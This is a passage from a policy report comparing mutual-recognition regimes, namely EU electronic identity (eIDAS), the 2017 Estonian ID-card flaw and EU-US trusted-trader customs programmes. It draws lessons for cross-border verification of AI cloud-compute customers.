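Switzerland is also preparing to admit medical devices approved by the FDA, possibly in the third quarter of 2027 (cash.ch's *Swiss Medtech kritisiert Tempo bei Zulassung von US-Medizintechnik*). It would then accept products approved under US rules, whereas under the 1998 agreement a European laboratory applies the importing country's rules.

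### Checking to Japan's rules or accepting Norway's

Japan could use either approach for cloud customers. If it recognised the *checker*, it would trust the Norwegian provider to check the Singaporean AI developer against Japan's own standard, including its lower ownership threshold.

If Japan recognised the *rule*, it would accept a file that met Norway's standard, even if the file left out smaller owners. The developer would answer only one set of questions.

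Recognising the checker gives the provider more work, because it has to learn the rules of every country where its customers might want to use the file. Some rules are easy to combine. If Norway, Canada and Japan set ownership thresholds of 25, 15 and 10 percent, a provider that records every owner with at least 10 percent covers all three. Lists of risky countries are harder to combine. If Japan and Canada list different countries, the provider has to ask about every country on either list.

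This approach should handle rule changes better. If Japan lowered its ownership threshold to 5 percent, a Norwegian provider that already checks customers against Japanese rules would start asking about smaller owners. Under the telecommunications annex, too, changes to either side's rules apply when they take effect at home. If Japan had accepted Norway's rule instead, it would have to decide whether Norway's 25 percent threshold was still good enough. Like the Swiss device makers, customers could lose recognition while the governments negotiated.

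However, cloud providers are less independent than testing laboratories. A laboratory also depends on fees from the companies whose products it tests, but it doesn't sell those products. The Norwegian provider would be checking a customer whose business it wanted. Norway could designate independent firms to do the checks, or Japan could audit the Norwegian supervisor, as the FDA audited drug inspectorates. An audit would require past work to examine. The FDA asked each authority for four inspection reports, and a newly created cloud supervisor might not have any.

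## Electronic identity across borders in the European Union

Mutual recognition of electronic identities is closer to what a cloud provider needs than mutual recognition of product tests, because it involves accepting another state's findings about people and companies rather than about phones and machines. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS, requires public services in each EU member state to accept certain electronic identities from the others. An Estonian can use her identity card to log in to a Spanish tax office's website, even if no Spanish official has ever checked who she is.

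An electronic identity can be a card with a chip, a phone app or anything else that lets people prove online who they are. eIDAS deals only with cross-border use. Each state still decides how to issue identities, as the European Parliament notes in its summary of the law.

### How a national identity becomes valid abroad

A state that wants others to accept its identity scheme has to *notify* the scheme to the European Commission. The state can issue the identities itself, appoint someone else to do it, or recognise identities that a private company issues. People must be able to use them for at least one public service in that state.

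Under the 2014 text, the process has four steps:

1. The state describes the scheme to the other member states at least six months before notifying it, so that they can review it.
2. The state notifies the Commission and explains who supervises the scheme, who is liable for errors and how it would suspend the scheme after a security breach.
3. The Commission adds the scheme to a public list within two months.
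4. Public services in other member states have up to 12 months from publication to start accepting the identities.

Even with the minimum notice, this can take 6 + 2 + 12 = 20 months.

The duty to accept a foreign electronic identity covers only online public services that require electronic identification with at least a "substantial" level of assurance, the middle of three levels. The foreign identity must meet the level that the service requires. A private company, such as a cloud provider, does not have to accept it. If the company chooses to, the issuing state can set terms for using its login system, which public services use free of charge.

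### A peer review that is not an audit

The other states' examination of a scheme is called a *peer review*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1568* (2025) sets out the current procedure. Each member state can choose whether to take part and pays its own costs. Reviewers normally form three working groups, which look at how the scheme enrols people, how the identity and login work, and how well the organisations behind them manage security. They have three months, or five if everyone involved agrees.

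The reviewers work mainly from documents that the state supplies. They can ask for more, but the state can refuse on grounds such as national security or trade secrets. If it refuses, it provides a summary or a redacted version. The final report lists what the state withheld but not its reasons.

The review ends with a published opinion on whether the scheme meets the requirements for the level it claims. The 2014 text does not require a favourable opinion for notification, so a state could apparently notify its scheme after a critical one. Under the 2025 rules, peer reviews "should not be understood as audits". The FDA's assessment of European drug inspectorates was more demanding, but a document review can take place before a scheme has a record to inspect, which would suit a newly created cloud supervisor.

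### What the three assurance levels require

The levels are low, substantial and high. They depend partly on the evidence that the issuer checks when it enrols a person or company. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1502* (2015) specifies this evidence. In these rules, an *authoritative source* is any source that people can rely on for accurate identity data, such as a population or company register.

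| Level | Evidence for a person | Evidence for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The issuer can assume that the person holds recognised evidence of identity and that it is genuine. An authoritative source knows that the identity exists | Recognised evidence appears valid. No authoritative source is known to show that the company is barred from acting |
| Substantial | The issuer verifies that the person holds the evidence, checks that it is genuine or that an authoritative source knows of it, and guards against lost, stolen or expired documents | The evidence shows name, legal form and any registration number. The issuer checks that it is genuine or known to an authoritative source, and guards against lost, stolen or expired documents |
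| High | The issuer also checks photo or biometric evidence against an authoritative source and compares the person's physical features | The evidence also includes a unique national identifier, and the issuer checks its validity against an authoritative source |

The table shows the main route to each level, but the rules also allow some alternatives, including reuse of an older check. For example, a Spanish issuer could enrol a person using a check that a Spanish bank had already done, if an independent assessment body confirmed that the bank's procedure gave equivalent assurance. For the high level, the issuer would also have to show that the result was still valid.

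This route is open only for checks done in the same member state, so the Spanish issuer could not use a French bank's check. But it could issue a new identity based on a notified one without repeating the identity check, and the rules do not appear to limit this to one country. A notified identity can therefore be reused in more countries than an ordinary customer file.

The assurance level also depends on the login. The substantial and high levels require at least two different kinds of proof, such as a card and a PIN. The kinds are something the person has, something the person knows and a physical feature. At the high level, the identity must also resist copying by very capable attackers. A scheme has to meet the requirements in every area, so careful enrolment can't make up for a weak login.

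### What Spain learns from an Estonian login

Suppose the Estonian woman owns a flat in Spain and wants to see her Spanish tax file. The tax office's website requires an identity with a "substantial" assurance level. When she chooses to log in with her Estonian card, the Spanish system's *node*, which connects it to other national identity systems, sends a request to the Estonian node. She proves who she is to the Estonian system with her card and PIN. The Estonian node then sends her details and the assurance level back to Spain.

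The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1501* (2015) lists the details that must move:

- current family name
- current first name
- date of birth
- a unique identifier that Estonia creates for cross-border use and changes as rarely as possible

Estonia may add a person's name at birth, place of birth, address and gender. Neither the required nor the optional data include a passport number or nationality, which Egan and Heim wanted cloud providers to collect.

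When someone uses an Estonian electronic identity to access a Spanish service, Spain gets no copy of her passport and no record of the Estonian check, so it has to rely on Estonia's confirmation of her identity. By contrast, a bank that relies on another bank's check must be able to get the supporting documents. The nodes that connect the two national systems don't keep her personal data, except as needed to investigate an incident. They must log at least which node handled each message, the message's identifier, and its date and time.

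The tax office still has to find her file. If it has recorded her under a Spanish tax number, the Estonian identifier won't match, and a name and date of birth may fit more than one person. A later amendment to eIDAS added an article on "cross-border identity matching", according to the contents list published by Better Regulation.

### What a company's identity leaves out

A company's only mandatory details are its current legal name and a unique identifier. The sending state can add the address, VAT number, tax reference number, company register identifier, Legal Entity Identifier (a code for parties to financial transactions), or numbers used for customs and excise duties. When an employee logs in for the company, the message includes both the company's details and the employee's.

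The rules call the link between employee and company a *binding*. At the substantial level, someone must have checked the employee's identity to at least that level, and an authoritative source must record and confirm that the employee acts for the company. The high level requires a high-level identity check of the employee and unique identifiers for both the employee and the company. National procedures must allow the binding to end, for example when the employee leaves. The employee can delegate the role to a colleague but remains accountable.

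| Fact that a cloud provider may need | Does the company's login provide it? |
|---|---|
| Legal name and an identifier | Yes |
| Address and tax number | Only if the sending state adds them |
| Identity of the person placing the order | Yes |
| That person's link to the company | Yes |
| Limits on what that person may sign | No |
| Other directors | No |
| Beneficial owners | No |
| Purpose of the rental, and the customer's own clients | No |

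Unlike an old customer file, each login shows whether the person placing a new order acts for the company, as long as the register behind it is up to date.

The login leaves out ownership, the part of the customer check that would save the most work if shared. Under the 2015 rules, an issuer can give a company a high-level identity without finding out who owns it, because "high" describes confidence that the company is the one it claims to be. A shell company with hidden owners could qualify if its registration papers were genuine. The common message format allows extra details relating to identification, so states could perhaps add owners, but they would first need to agree on who counts as an owner.

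The Singaporean AI developer from the earlier example would have a more basic problem, because eIDAS covers only schemes that member states notify. Estonia issues cards to *e-residents*, foreigners who use its online services from abroad, so one of the developer's directors could hold a card. It would prove her identity, but not that she acted for the developer unless an authoritative source recorded that link, and Estonian registers probably have no record of a company in Singapore.

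### Who is liable for a false identity

Under eIDAS, liability depends on which part of the system failed.

| Failure | Who is liable |
|---|---|
| The identity contains details that belong to someone else | The state that notified the scheme |
| The state does not keep its online confirmation service available | The state that notified the scheme |
| The issuer assigns the card to the wrong person | The issuer |
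| The login system does not work correctly | The operator of the login system |

Each is liable only for damage it causes intentionally or negligently, under national liability rules. The 2014 text sets no amount of compensation. It also leaves in place the parties' other liabilities under national law, so the Spanish tax office could still be liable to a taxpayer whose file it showed to an impostor.

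Even with these limits, the home side accepts more responsibility than a foreign bank does under FATF's rules on reliance. A state could find that responsibility harder to accept for cloud customers. If an impostor used a false company identity to rent 4,000 chips and never paid, a court could measure the provider's loss from the bill. The court would find it much harder to value the harm from a model that the impostor trained on those chips, or to decide how much of that harm a negligent official had caused.

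### The flaw in Estonia's identity cards

If a breach makes a notified scheme unreliable for cross-border logins, the home state must suspend or revoke the affected part without delay and inform the Commission and the other states. It restores the service once it has fixed the problem. If the fix takes more than three months, the state must withdraw the scheme. The 2014 articles on mutual recognition give a host state no express power to suspend a foreign scheme. Under the EU-US agreement on product testing, by contrast, the importing side can insist that a laboratory be suspended.

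In 2017, researchers found a flaw in the chips on Estonia's identity cards. Each card has a secret *private key*, which the cardholder uses to log in and sign documents, and a matching *public key*, which others use to check those logins and signatures. On the faulty chips, someone with enough computing power could have calculated the private key from the public one and impersonated the cardholder.

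Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) learned of the flaw from the researchers on 30 August. It announced the problem on 5 September in *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017), which put the number of affected cards at almost 750,000. The authority called the risk theoretical, restricted access to the database of public keys and kept the cards valid.

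RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) later raised the figure to about 800,000, in a country of 1.3 million people. The authority released a software update on 25 October, and the mass updating that began on 31 October soon ran into technical problems. Estonia suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards from midnight on 3 November. The prime minister, Jüri Ratas, said the state could not afford identity theft, according to *Estonia blocks electronic ID cards* (2017). Postimees' *ID-card certificates to be suspended tonight* reported that only about 40,000 cards had received the update by then, which explains why fewer cards were suspended than were affected.

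The affected cards had remained in use for 65 days after the researchers' warning. The *Estonian eID article* (2017) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, highlighted the official statement of 5 September that the risk did not justify cancelling them. Estonia had a reason to wait, since cancelling the cards before it had an update would have disrupted health and tax services and the exchange of government documents. Officials said nobody had broken the digital signature, although Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet* reported that work by a scientist in Tartu suggested otherwise.

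Suspension was less drastic than revocation because a cardholder could install the update and use the same card again. About 327,000 cardholders had installed it by 8 December. Estonia planned to revoke the remaining certificates on 1 April 2018. According to RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), other countries revoked their affected certificates. A state could suspend a cloud customer's verified status while a provider corrected its file, so the customer would not have to start verification again.

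Estonia did not notify its cards under eIDAS until 2018, so during the crisis other states had no duty to accept them and the rules on suspending notified schemes did not apply. Even if the rules had applied, it would have been unclear when Estonia had to act, because the duty to suspend applies to a breach or a partial compromise, and a known weakness that nobody has exploited may be neither.

### What other countries told Estonia, and what Estonia told them

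The researchers, Czech mathematicians, had warned the chip manufacturer Infineon in February 2017, according to Valtna-Dvořák's thesis *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (2020). The thesis draws on interviews with 41 Estonian experts closely involved in the crisis.

Austria had the same problem and told other states before Estonia learned of it from the researchers. Austria had revoked all certificates that one provider had issued before 9 June 2017. Postimees reports that RIA read the warning and decided it did not concern Estonian cards, although it contained technical terms that should have raised suspicion. Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees said the warning was too general for the officials who handled it to see its relevance.

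Estonia later sent its own notice to the other member states, reporting a threat rather than an incident because some officials feared that reporting an incident would force them to revoke the cards at once. A government legal analysis concluded that this fear was unfounded and that the notice served only to inform others. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, praised the notice for its detail, according to the interviewees, but Spain, Slovakia and Poland, which also had faulty chips, did not understand it well.

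RIA concluded that the notification system worked for incidents with proven effects but was poorly suited to weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited. At least a billion chips worldwide had the flaw, and identity documents in at least ten other countries and territories contained these chips. In ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* (2017), a former Estonian president complained that other affected countries were keeping quiet.

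A similar confusion could easily arise with cloud customers. If a Norwegian provider discovered that its software had recorded the wrong owners for some companies, Norwegian officials might hesitate to call this a breach before they knew of any misuse, but Japanese officials would still want to know. A useful notice would name the provider and the dates of the faulty checks, so that Japanese officials could search their own records without understanding the software error.

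Some of the experts also doubted that the European system created much trust. One was surprised that no other country had asked how Estonia changed its cards, who tested the update or who checked it. The experts preferred SOG-IS, an arrangement in which 17 European countries audit each other's security certification. Another objected to peer review itself, asking why states that accept a German passport without reviewing it should review a German electronic identity.

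The comparison with passports is weaker than it looks, because forging a passport takes work each time and a border officer can examine it, whereas one faulty chip design put hundreds of thousands of Estonian identities at risk at once. The experts had also managed the crisis themselves, so they had some incentive to blame European procedures. But their complaint that nobody asked about the changes was fair, and the 2025 rules partly address it. A state must now report changes that are likely to affect the security of a notified scheme, and any member state can request an updated peer review. Estonia began a new notification in November 2025, and Belitšev (2025) signed its letter inviting the other member states to review the cards.

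### Digital identity wallets

The European Parliament and Council's *eIDAS Regulation* (2024) amended the 2014 law to create a European digital identity framework, which includes identity wallets. A wallet is a phone app that lets people identify themselves to public and private services and share digital documents. Member states must issue wallets by the end of 2026, according to the *Letter to member states regarding funding calls 2025*.

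People who already have a substantial-level identity won't necessarily have to enrol in person. European Commission rules from 2026 let them meet the requirements for a high-level identity by combining their existing one with additional remote checks. A Commission page from May 2026 lists the technical rules on identity data as adopted, with amendments in progress.

Wallets can also hold *electronic attestations of attributes*, which are digital statements about the holder issued by someone else. This could make wallets more useful than the older login for cloud customer checks. An attestation might be a statement that a person is a director of a company, or a signed record of a cloud customer's status. Its value would depend on who issued it and what they had checked, because an electronically signed statement about ownership, for example, can still be false.

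Privacy groups worry that services will ask for more identity information than they need. eIDAS protects the use of pseudonyms where the law doesn't require identification. An open letter published by AK Europa (2026) warned that the draft wallet rules would let a service insist on a user's legal identity without justifying it. The concern would matter less for large cloud rentals in a country that legally requires customer checks. But if the law required checks only above a certain amount of computing power, customers below that threshold would have good reason to object when a provider demanded their legal identity.

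A proposed EU business wallet would extend the idea to companies. The existing system already supplies a company's name and identifier, so a provider that has to identify beneficial owners mainly needs to know whether the wallet would also carry verified ownership information.

States outside the EU could start from a 2022 model law on the cross-border recognition of identity services from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law. States can copy or adapt a model law, but it has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it. Norway and Japan would have no shared institution like the Commission to publish a list of accepted schemes, so they would have to agree who decides whether a scheme is reliable enough and how quickly one country must tell the other when a scheme fails.

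## Customs agreements on trusted traders

An electronic identity shows who a company is, but not whether it deserves trust. Customs authorities judge this for companies that ship goods through *trusted-trader programmes*, in which they examine a company's security and legal record and then inspect its goods less often. Many customs authorities accept each other's conclusions.

The European Union and the United States have recognised each other's trusted trader programmes since 2012. Goods from an exporter that German customs has vetted can get a lower risk score at a US port, but US officers can still open the containers. US approval of data centre operators also depended on vetting companies, but the United States did that vetting itself.

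### How a company becomes a trusted trader

The EU calls its trusted traders *Authorised Economic Operators* (AEOs). They can hold a status for simplified customs procedures, one for security and safety, or both. Other countries recognise only the security and safety status. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs the US programme, the *Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism* (CTPAT), which began in November 2001. The programme has three tiers. A company enters Tier 1 after CBP reviews its documents, and reaches Tier 2 once a CBP specialist has visited and confirmed that it meets the security criteria. Tier 3 is for companies that exceed the criteria.

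The figures below come from the European Court of Auditors' *Opérateurs économiques agréés* (2023) and, for the United States, from *Supply Chain Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| | EU programme | US programme |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 18,210 authorisations at the end of 2022 | Almost 11,000 members in August 2025 |
| Share of trade | 74 percent of imports and 83 percent of exports involved a member in 2020 | Over 51 percent of imports by value in 2023 |
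| What customs examines | Customs and tax record, record-keeping, solvency, competence, security | Security of sites, cargo, staff, computers and business partners |
| Repeat visits | At least every three years for security, in the countries audited | At least every four years |
| Status that the other side recognises | Security and safety | Tiers 2 and 3 |

Excluding Tier 1 addressed a weakness in the US programme. In 2005, GAO's *Cargo Security* had criticised CBP for granting benefits before verifying companies' claims about their own security.

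### Two programmes that are compatible but not the same

The US-EU Joint Customs Cooperation Committee (2012), made up of customs officials from both sides, adopted the mutual recognition decision on 4 May 2012. Recognition started on 1 July, according to Professional Security. The committee found the two programmes' membership standards "compatible" after the customs authorities completed joint validations. The decision does not include the number of companies they visited or their findings.

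The European Court of Auditors describes the EU's usual procedure. The European Commission compares the other country's programme with the EU's, in law and in practice. Commission officials and customs experts from member states then join the other country's officials on site visits to examine how companies qualify and what benefits they receive. If the programmes are similar enough, the Commission drafts an agreement for the member states to approve.

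Compatible programmes can still differ greatly, even inside the EU. A company can't become an AEO if it has seriously broken customs or tax rules, but EU law does not define "seriously". Bulgaria counts any customs offence that brings a fine above 25,000 leva. The Netherlands counts only offences for which a court could order pre-trial detention, which generally means a possible prison sentence of at least four years. Denmark, Ireland and Spain decide case by case. A Bulgarian company could therefore lose its AEO status for an offence that would not affect a Dutch company's status, and the United States would recognise the Dutch company.

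Both programmes have also changed since 2012. The decision covers them as they stood then, and notes that later changes may require more joint validations. The EU introduced new criteria in 2016, and member states had to reassess all 14,707 existing authorisations by May 2019. One of the five countries the auditors visited fully reassessed only 40 percent of its companies. CBP updated its criteria in 2020, and the Commission compared them on paper with the EU's. The auditors concluded that the Commission did not monitor its recognition agreements systematically.

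### Matching a company's numbers

Before US customs can lower a German exporter's risk score, it has to find the company in its own records. This is difficult because the EU and the US identify companies by different numbers. EU customs authorities use an EORI number, which identifies a company throughout the EU. US import forms use a manufacturer identification number (MID), and one company may have several.

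The German company first consents in writing to its details being sent abroad. The 2012 decision lets the customs authorities exchange its name, address, membership status, date of authorisation or validation, any suspension or revocation, an identification number, and any other details they agree on. CBP's *C-TPAT Mutual Recognition* (2016) explains that the company then enters its EORI number, its addresses and the MIDs for each address on a US website. CBP rejects the registration if it has no record of the EORI number or if someone has already registered it. Otherwise, an official decides whether to accept the company and each of its MIDs.

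US customs learns that the company passed and when, but unlike a relying bank, it does not routinely receive the details behind the result.

The matching matters most when the US importer is not a CTPAT member. Diaz Trade Law's *CBP Now Has Mutual Recognition with EU for C-TPAT* explains that a shipment to a member already gets the benefit through the importer's own number. British companies must also keep their MIDs up to date, but HMRC's *Mutual Recognition* says that partner countries other than the US automatically recognise British companies that have consented to data sharing.

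A mutual recognition agreement has no practical effect unless the two sides exchange data. The EU signed one with Andorra in January 2012, but it was still not operating at the end of 2022 because the two sides exchanged no data.

### A lower score, but no exemption from inspection

CBP's computer system gives every arriving shipment a risk score. A company's membership in a trusted trader program can lower the score, which generally makes an inspection less likely. Officers may still examine any shipment when they consider it necessary, for example during an operation against drug smuggling.

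Under the 2012 decision, each side should treat the other's members much as it treats its own, "to the extent practicable and possible", and count their status in their favour when it assesses risk. The decision sets no minimum reduction in inspections. It also gives no one any rights, so a German exporter whose containers US officers keep opening could not use it to demand better treatment. CBP had 19 recognition arrangements in July 2025 and regards them as non-binding understandings.

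Member states differ in how much they reduce checks on AEOs, even for EU companies. One of the countries audited cut physical and documentary checks on AEOs by half. Another did not always consider AEO status when it chose whom to inspect.

Recognition can also help a company's partners. When a firm applies for AEO status, it has to show that the companies it deals with are secure. The European Commission says a business partner with trusted status in a recognised country generally needs no further security declaration. A cloud provider that had to assess a reseller could similarly use the reseller's trusted status in a recognised country.

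### Suspending a member

Either side can stop giving benefits to any of the other's members without asking the joint committee. If US officers found cocaine in the German company's container, they could withdraw its lower score immediately. They would then have to inform the EU side promptly, and German customs would decide whether the company should lose its status at home.

If German customs acted first, the data exchanged between the two sides would include the suspension, but the decision sets no deadline in days for passing it on. It is unclear whether German customs would have to warn the United States during its investigation, because the duty to report irregularities covers only members that the other side authorised. A separate duty to report significant doubts about data already sent might require such a warning.

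To end the whole arrangement, either side "should" give 30 days' written notice, compared with six months under the EU-US agreement on product testing.

These clauses depend on the home authority noticing a problem and recording it. EU law requires member states to enter every suspension and revocation in a shared database. In its reply to the auditors, *The Authorised Economic Operators* (2023), the European Commission acknowledged that they do not do so consistently. A suspension missing from that database could presumably fail to reach foreign partners as well. EU countries were also slow to share information with each other. When one country asked another about an applicant and got no answer within 80 days, EU law treated the criteria in question as met. During the period audited, 15 member states left 94 of 1,071 such requests unanswered.

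The US record is no better. CBP's guidance requires a formal analysis of every security incident that involves a CTPAT member, such as a drug seizure. GAO counted about 2,200 such incidents in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, but only 35 analyses.

In September 2021, CBP recorded a seizure of prescription medicine involving a member airline and decided not to investigate, without giving a reason. The airline was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023. CBP reinstated it in April 2024, and it was involved in another 76 incidents by the end of that September. Airlines carry other people's goods, and CBP may log every member linked to a seizure before it knows who was at fault, so these counts don't prove that the airline was careless. But during the two years before the suspension, a foreign customs authority that looked up the airline's status would have found a member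 in good standing.

The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, which include written criteria for deciding when to investigate or suspend a member.

### Are trusted traders safer?

CTPAT members handled about half of US imports by value but were involved in only about 1 percent of the roughly 215,000 security incidents that CBP recorded in those five years. Much of this difference may come from how the incidents were counted, so it may be weaker evidence for vetting than it appears.

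Express delivery companies accounted for 173,972 of the incidents. If none of the members' incidents involved express parcels, their share of the remainder was:

2,200 ÷ (214,941 − 173,972) = 5.4 percent

This is still low for companies that account for half the trade. But officers inspect members' goods less often, so they have fewer chances to find anything. CBP's central log also leaves out incidents that its field offices found or that members reported themselves. A fairer test would inspect a random sample of shipments from members and non-members at the same rate and compare the results, but GAO doesn't describe one.

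About 4 percent of members (480 companies) were involved in at least one incident. CBP recorded 166 suspensions and removals among them, or 35 percent, but GAO found 30 apparent duplicates in those records, so the true share may be lower.

### Are the benefits real?

Companies have long complained that trusted status brings them little benefit, and neither the US nor the EU has good data to test this. In 2017, GAO found that CBP could not determine how much members benefited, because its data on inspections, holds and processing times were unreliable. GAO's 2026 report says that CBP has since acted on the 2017 recommendations, but it gives no inspection rates or clearance times for members. The EU has set no numerical targets for its programme, and member states supply performance data voluntarily.

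The European Court of Auditors therefore surveyed AEOs. Among those that replied, 60 percent had noticed fewer checks because of their status, 49 percent had received advance notice of inspections, and 35 percent had received priority when customs selected their goods for inspection. These are impressions, and a company can't easily know how often customs would have inspected it without the status.

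Foreign members probably gain less. In four of the five countries the auditors visited, the customs computer did not automatically recognise members from partner countries. These companies had to tell customs about their status, and even then might get no benefit. Only the Netherlands loaded foreign members' details into its own system. EU countries did not reliably recognise even each other's AEOs. Spain recognised them only if they were registered as Spanish taxpayers, and Bulgaria did not recognise them at all.

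The Commission accepted the auditors' recommendations but replied that granting the benefits was up to member states and that the law allows customs to withhold some benefits when particular goods pose a risk. It also cited a forthcoming study in which a large majority of AEOs thought that the programme's benefits outweighed its costs. This is fair evidence that the programme has value, although companies that found it worthless may never have joined or may have left. It is little evidence of the value of recognition abroad, which is only one of the benefits.

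### Partial trust in a cloud customer check

The customs model gives a host state a choice between accepting a foreign check completely and repeating it. Japan could let its providers accept most Norwegian customer files after a short review, and require a full check of a random sample. With the invented costs used earlier, $300 for a review and $2,000 for a full check, fully checking one customer in ten would cost on average:

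$300 + (0.1 × $2,000) = $500 per customer

The provider would still save $1,500 per customer, but it would take many customers for the sample to show how often Norwegian files were wrong. If Norwegian providers missed an important owner in 2 percent of cases, Japan would need about 150 full checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such mistake (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 0.95). A single provider might never have that many shared customers, so the Japanese supervisor would have to combine results from all providers.

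Sampling is also riskier for customer checks than for cargo. A trusted trader sends many shipments, and each one gives customs a new chance to catch a violation. The Singaporean AI developer might sign one contract for 4,000 chips and train its model within a month. If the sample missed it, a later check might come too late, so Japan would probably want to fully check every customer of that size and sample only the smaller ones.

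## What the cases share and where they differ

Customs authorities on both sides of the Atlantic accept each other's checks, but in several of the other cases one state or firm decides alone whether a foreign check is good enough. In the table below, a *checker* is whoever carries out a check, such as a laboratory or a bank.

| Case | What the host side accepts | Who decides | Evidence | Who answers for a bad check | Data that moves | How it ends |
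|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 US cloud proposal | A checker (the reseller), working to US rules | The US supplier, under government rules | Written programme, yearly certification | The US supplier | The programme and reports on training runs | The supplier cuts off the reseller |
| US chip rules | A firm: formerly an approved operator, now a data centre whose checks count as evidence | Bureau of Industry and Security | Records of the data centre's customer checks | The chip supplier; the data centre for later changes of use | Customer and ownership information | A change of policy, or a warning sign the supplier can't resolve |
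| Reliance between banks | A checker (another bank) | The relying bank, within legal limits | Adequate rules and supervision | Usually the relying bank | Customer details at once, documents on request | The relying bank stops relying |
| EU money-laundering list | A country's rules and supervisors | Member states jointly, then each for itself | Mostly FATF evaluations | The relying bank | Proof that the foreign bank qualifies | Removal from the list; the law behind it expired in 2017 |
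| EU equivalence in finance | A country's rules and supervisors, then single firms | The Commission, then ESMA | Comparison of rules, cooperation agreement | The foreign firm, mainly to its home supervisor | Supervisory information | Repeal or expiry |
| Product testing | A checker (laboratory or inspectorate); with Switzerland, equivalent rules too | Both sides | Proof of competence; for drugs, observed audits | The manufacturer, under the importing side's law | Certificates and inspection reports | Suspension, notice or outdated rules |
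| EU electronic identity | A person or company | The home state notifies, and EU law binds the rest | Peer review, mainly of documents | The notifying state, the issuer or the login operator | A name, an identifier and a few other details | The home state suspends or withdraws the scheme |
| Customs | A firm (the trusted trader) | Both sides, with discretion for each officer | Joint site visits | The trader, which can lose its status | Name, address, status, identification number | At once for one firm; 30 days' notice for the whole arrangement |

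The European Union and the United States each take part in six of these cases, so any pattern may partly reflect how those two negotiate.

The amount of data exchanged depends largely on who vouches for the result. Customs authorities and national identity systems send little more than a name, a number and a status. Banks and chip suppliers, which remain responsible for mistakes, want the details behind the result. Drug regulators are an exception, because they exchange full inspection reports even though public authorities wrote them.

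Responsibility usually stays with the firm that accepts someone else's customer check. The exceptions are the US bank identification rule and the EU identity system, and in both, a single legal system has jurisdiction over whoever made the mistake.

### Managed recognition

*Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) describes mutual recognition as a transfer of authority from the host state to the home state. A Norwegian rule then takes effect in Japan because Japan has agreed to it. In the two US cloud cases, the United States also extends its rules abroad, but it does so unilaterally. Its 2024 approval scheme for data centres did require the host country to assure the US government that technology sent there would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). This assurance was in addition to the US vetting.

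Nicolaidis and Shaffer argue that states never recognise each other's rules unconditionally. They call the result *managed* recognition, and find that states adjust it in four ways:

- prior conditions, meaning how similar the two systems must be at the start
- automaticity, meaning whether a foreign result counts immediately or the host can add checks of its own
- scope, meaning the activities and customers covered
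- later guarantees, such as monitoring and a right to withdraw

A state can relax one of these if it tightens another. The FDA, the US drug regulator, spent years on prior conditions and now accepts most European inspection reports without repeating the work. Customs authorities could accept programmes that were only compatible, because their officers can still open any container. The EU's 2008 list of equivalent countries was loose in almost every respect. It relied on existing evaluations and covered a country's whole anti-money-laundering system, and the main safeguard was a bank's own suspicion.

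### Joint inspection helps, but it isn't enough

Recognition followed joint inspection in only some of the cases. For drug factories, it came after years of such work, with the FDA observing European audits from 2014. Customs officials also visited companies together before the 2012 decision. The clearest exception is the 2008 list, which EU governments agreed without inspecting anything together. Reviewers of electronic identity schemes also work mainly from documents.

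Mutual recognition can also fail after long preparation. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016), an OECD paper, examines the 1998 EU-US agreement. The annexes on electrical safety, drugs and medical devices all had long transition periods, with committee meetings, training seminars and a few site visits, but none of the three was working by 2016.

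The drug annex recovered after Congress authorised the FDA to recognise foreign inspections, whereas OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, had entered the electrical annex without settled rules for relying on foreign inspectors. An agency's legal power to accept a foreign check may therefore matter as much as its confidence in the foreign inspectors, though one agreement is weak evidence.

### Narrow agreements, and who wants them

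Narrow agreements have a better record than broad ones, but not by much. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that only two of the six sectors in the 1998 agreement were in operation, covering a fifth of the trade the two sides had expected. The later drug agreement had a limited scope, which left out vaccines, and it succeeded. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, also kept its task manageable by comparing EU rules one requirement at a time. But the electrical annex was narrow and failed, while the EU-Swiss agreement covers 20 product categories and still works for most of them.

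Commercial demand may explain these results better than scope does. Nicolaidis and Shaffer report that no group in the United States pressed for the electrical annex. American manufacturers could already sell in Europe without an independent test, and OSHA-approved laboratories would have faced new competitors. Telecommunications companies wanted the agreement on their products because components may cross several borders during production, and delays at each border are expensive.

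Demand for mutual recognition of cloud customer checks would probably be uneven too. Large providers that can already share files between their own subsidiaries may be happy for smaller rivals to keep repeating the checks.

Even a successful agreement may leave most of the cost in place. Correia de Brito and colleagues cite estimates that technical barriers between the EU and the United States cost 19 to 23 percent for telecommunications equipment, which had a working agreement, and 6.5 percent for electrical goods, which had none. They infer that different rules cost companies more than duplicate tests do. The comparison is rough because the two industries differ in many other ways, but it is consistent with the 2024 US estimates for cloud companies, in which maintaining a programme cost more than checking the customers.

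### Emergency powers

Host states normally keep the power to withdraw recognition or its benefits quickly. US customs can withdraw a European trader's lower risk score immediately, either side can suspend recognition of a drug inspectorate by giving written reasons, and the Commission can suspend its decision on UK clearing houses at any time. The EU's electronic identity law is an exception, because its 2014 articles on recognition give a host state no express power to suspend a foreign scheme.

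Nicolaidis's *Implementing MRAs* (mutual recognition agreements) explains why this power matters. The host state promises market access, the home state promises good supervision, and neither can be sure that the other will keep its promise. Economists call such a deal an insecure contract. Nicolaidis recommends that the parties agree in advance when each may withdraw, and suggests starting with a trial period. The temporary decisions on UK clearing houses are a little like a trial period, except that the EU alone decides whether to extend them.

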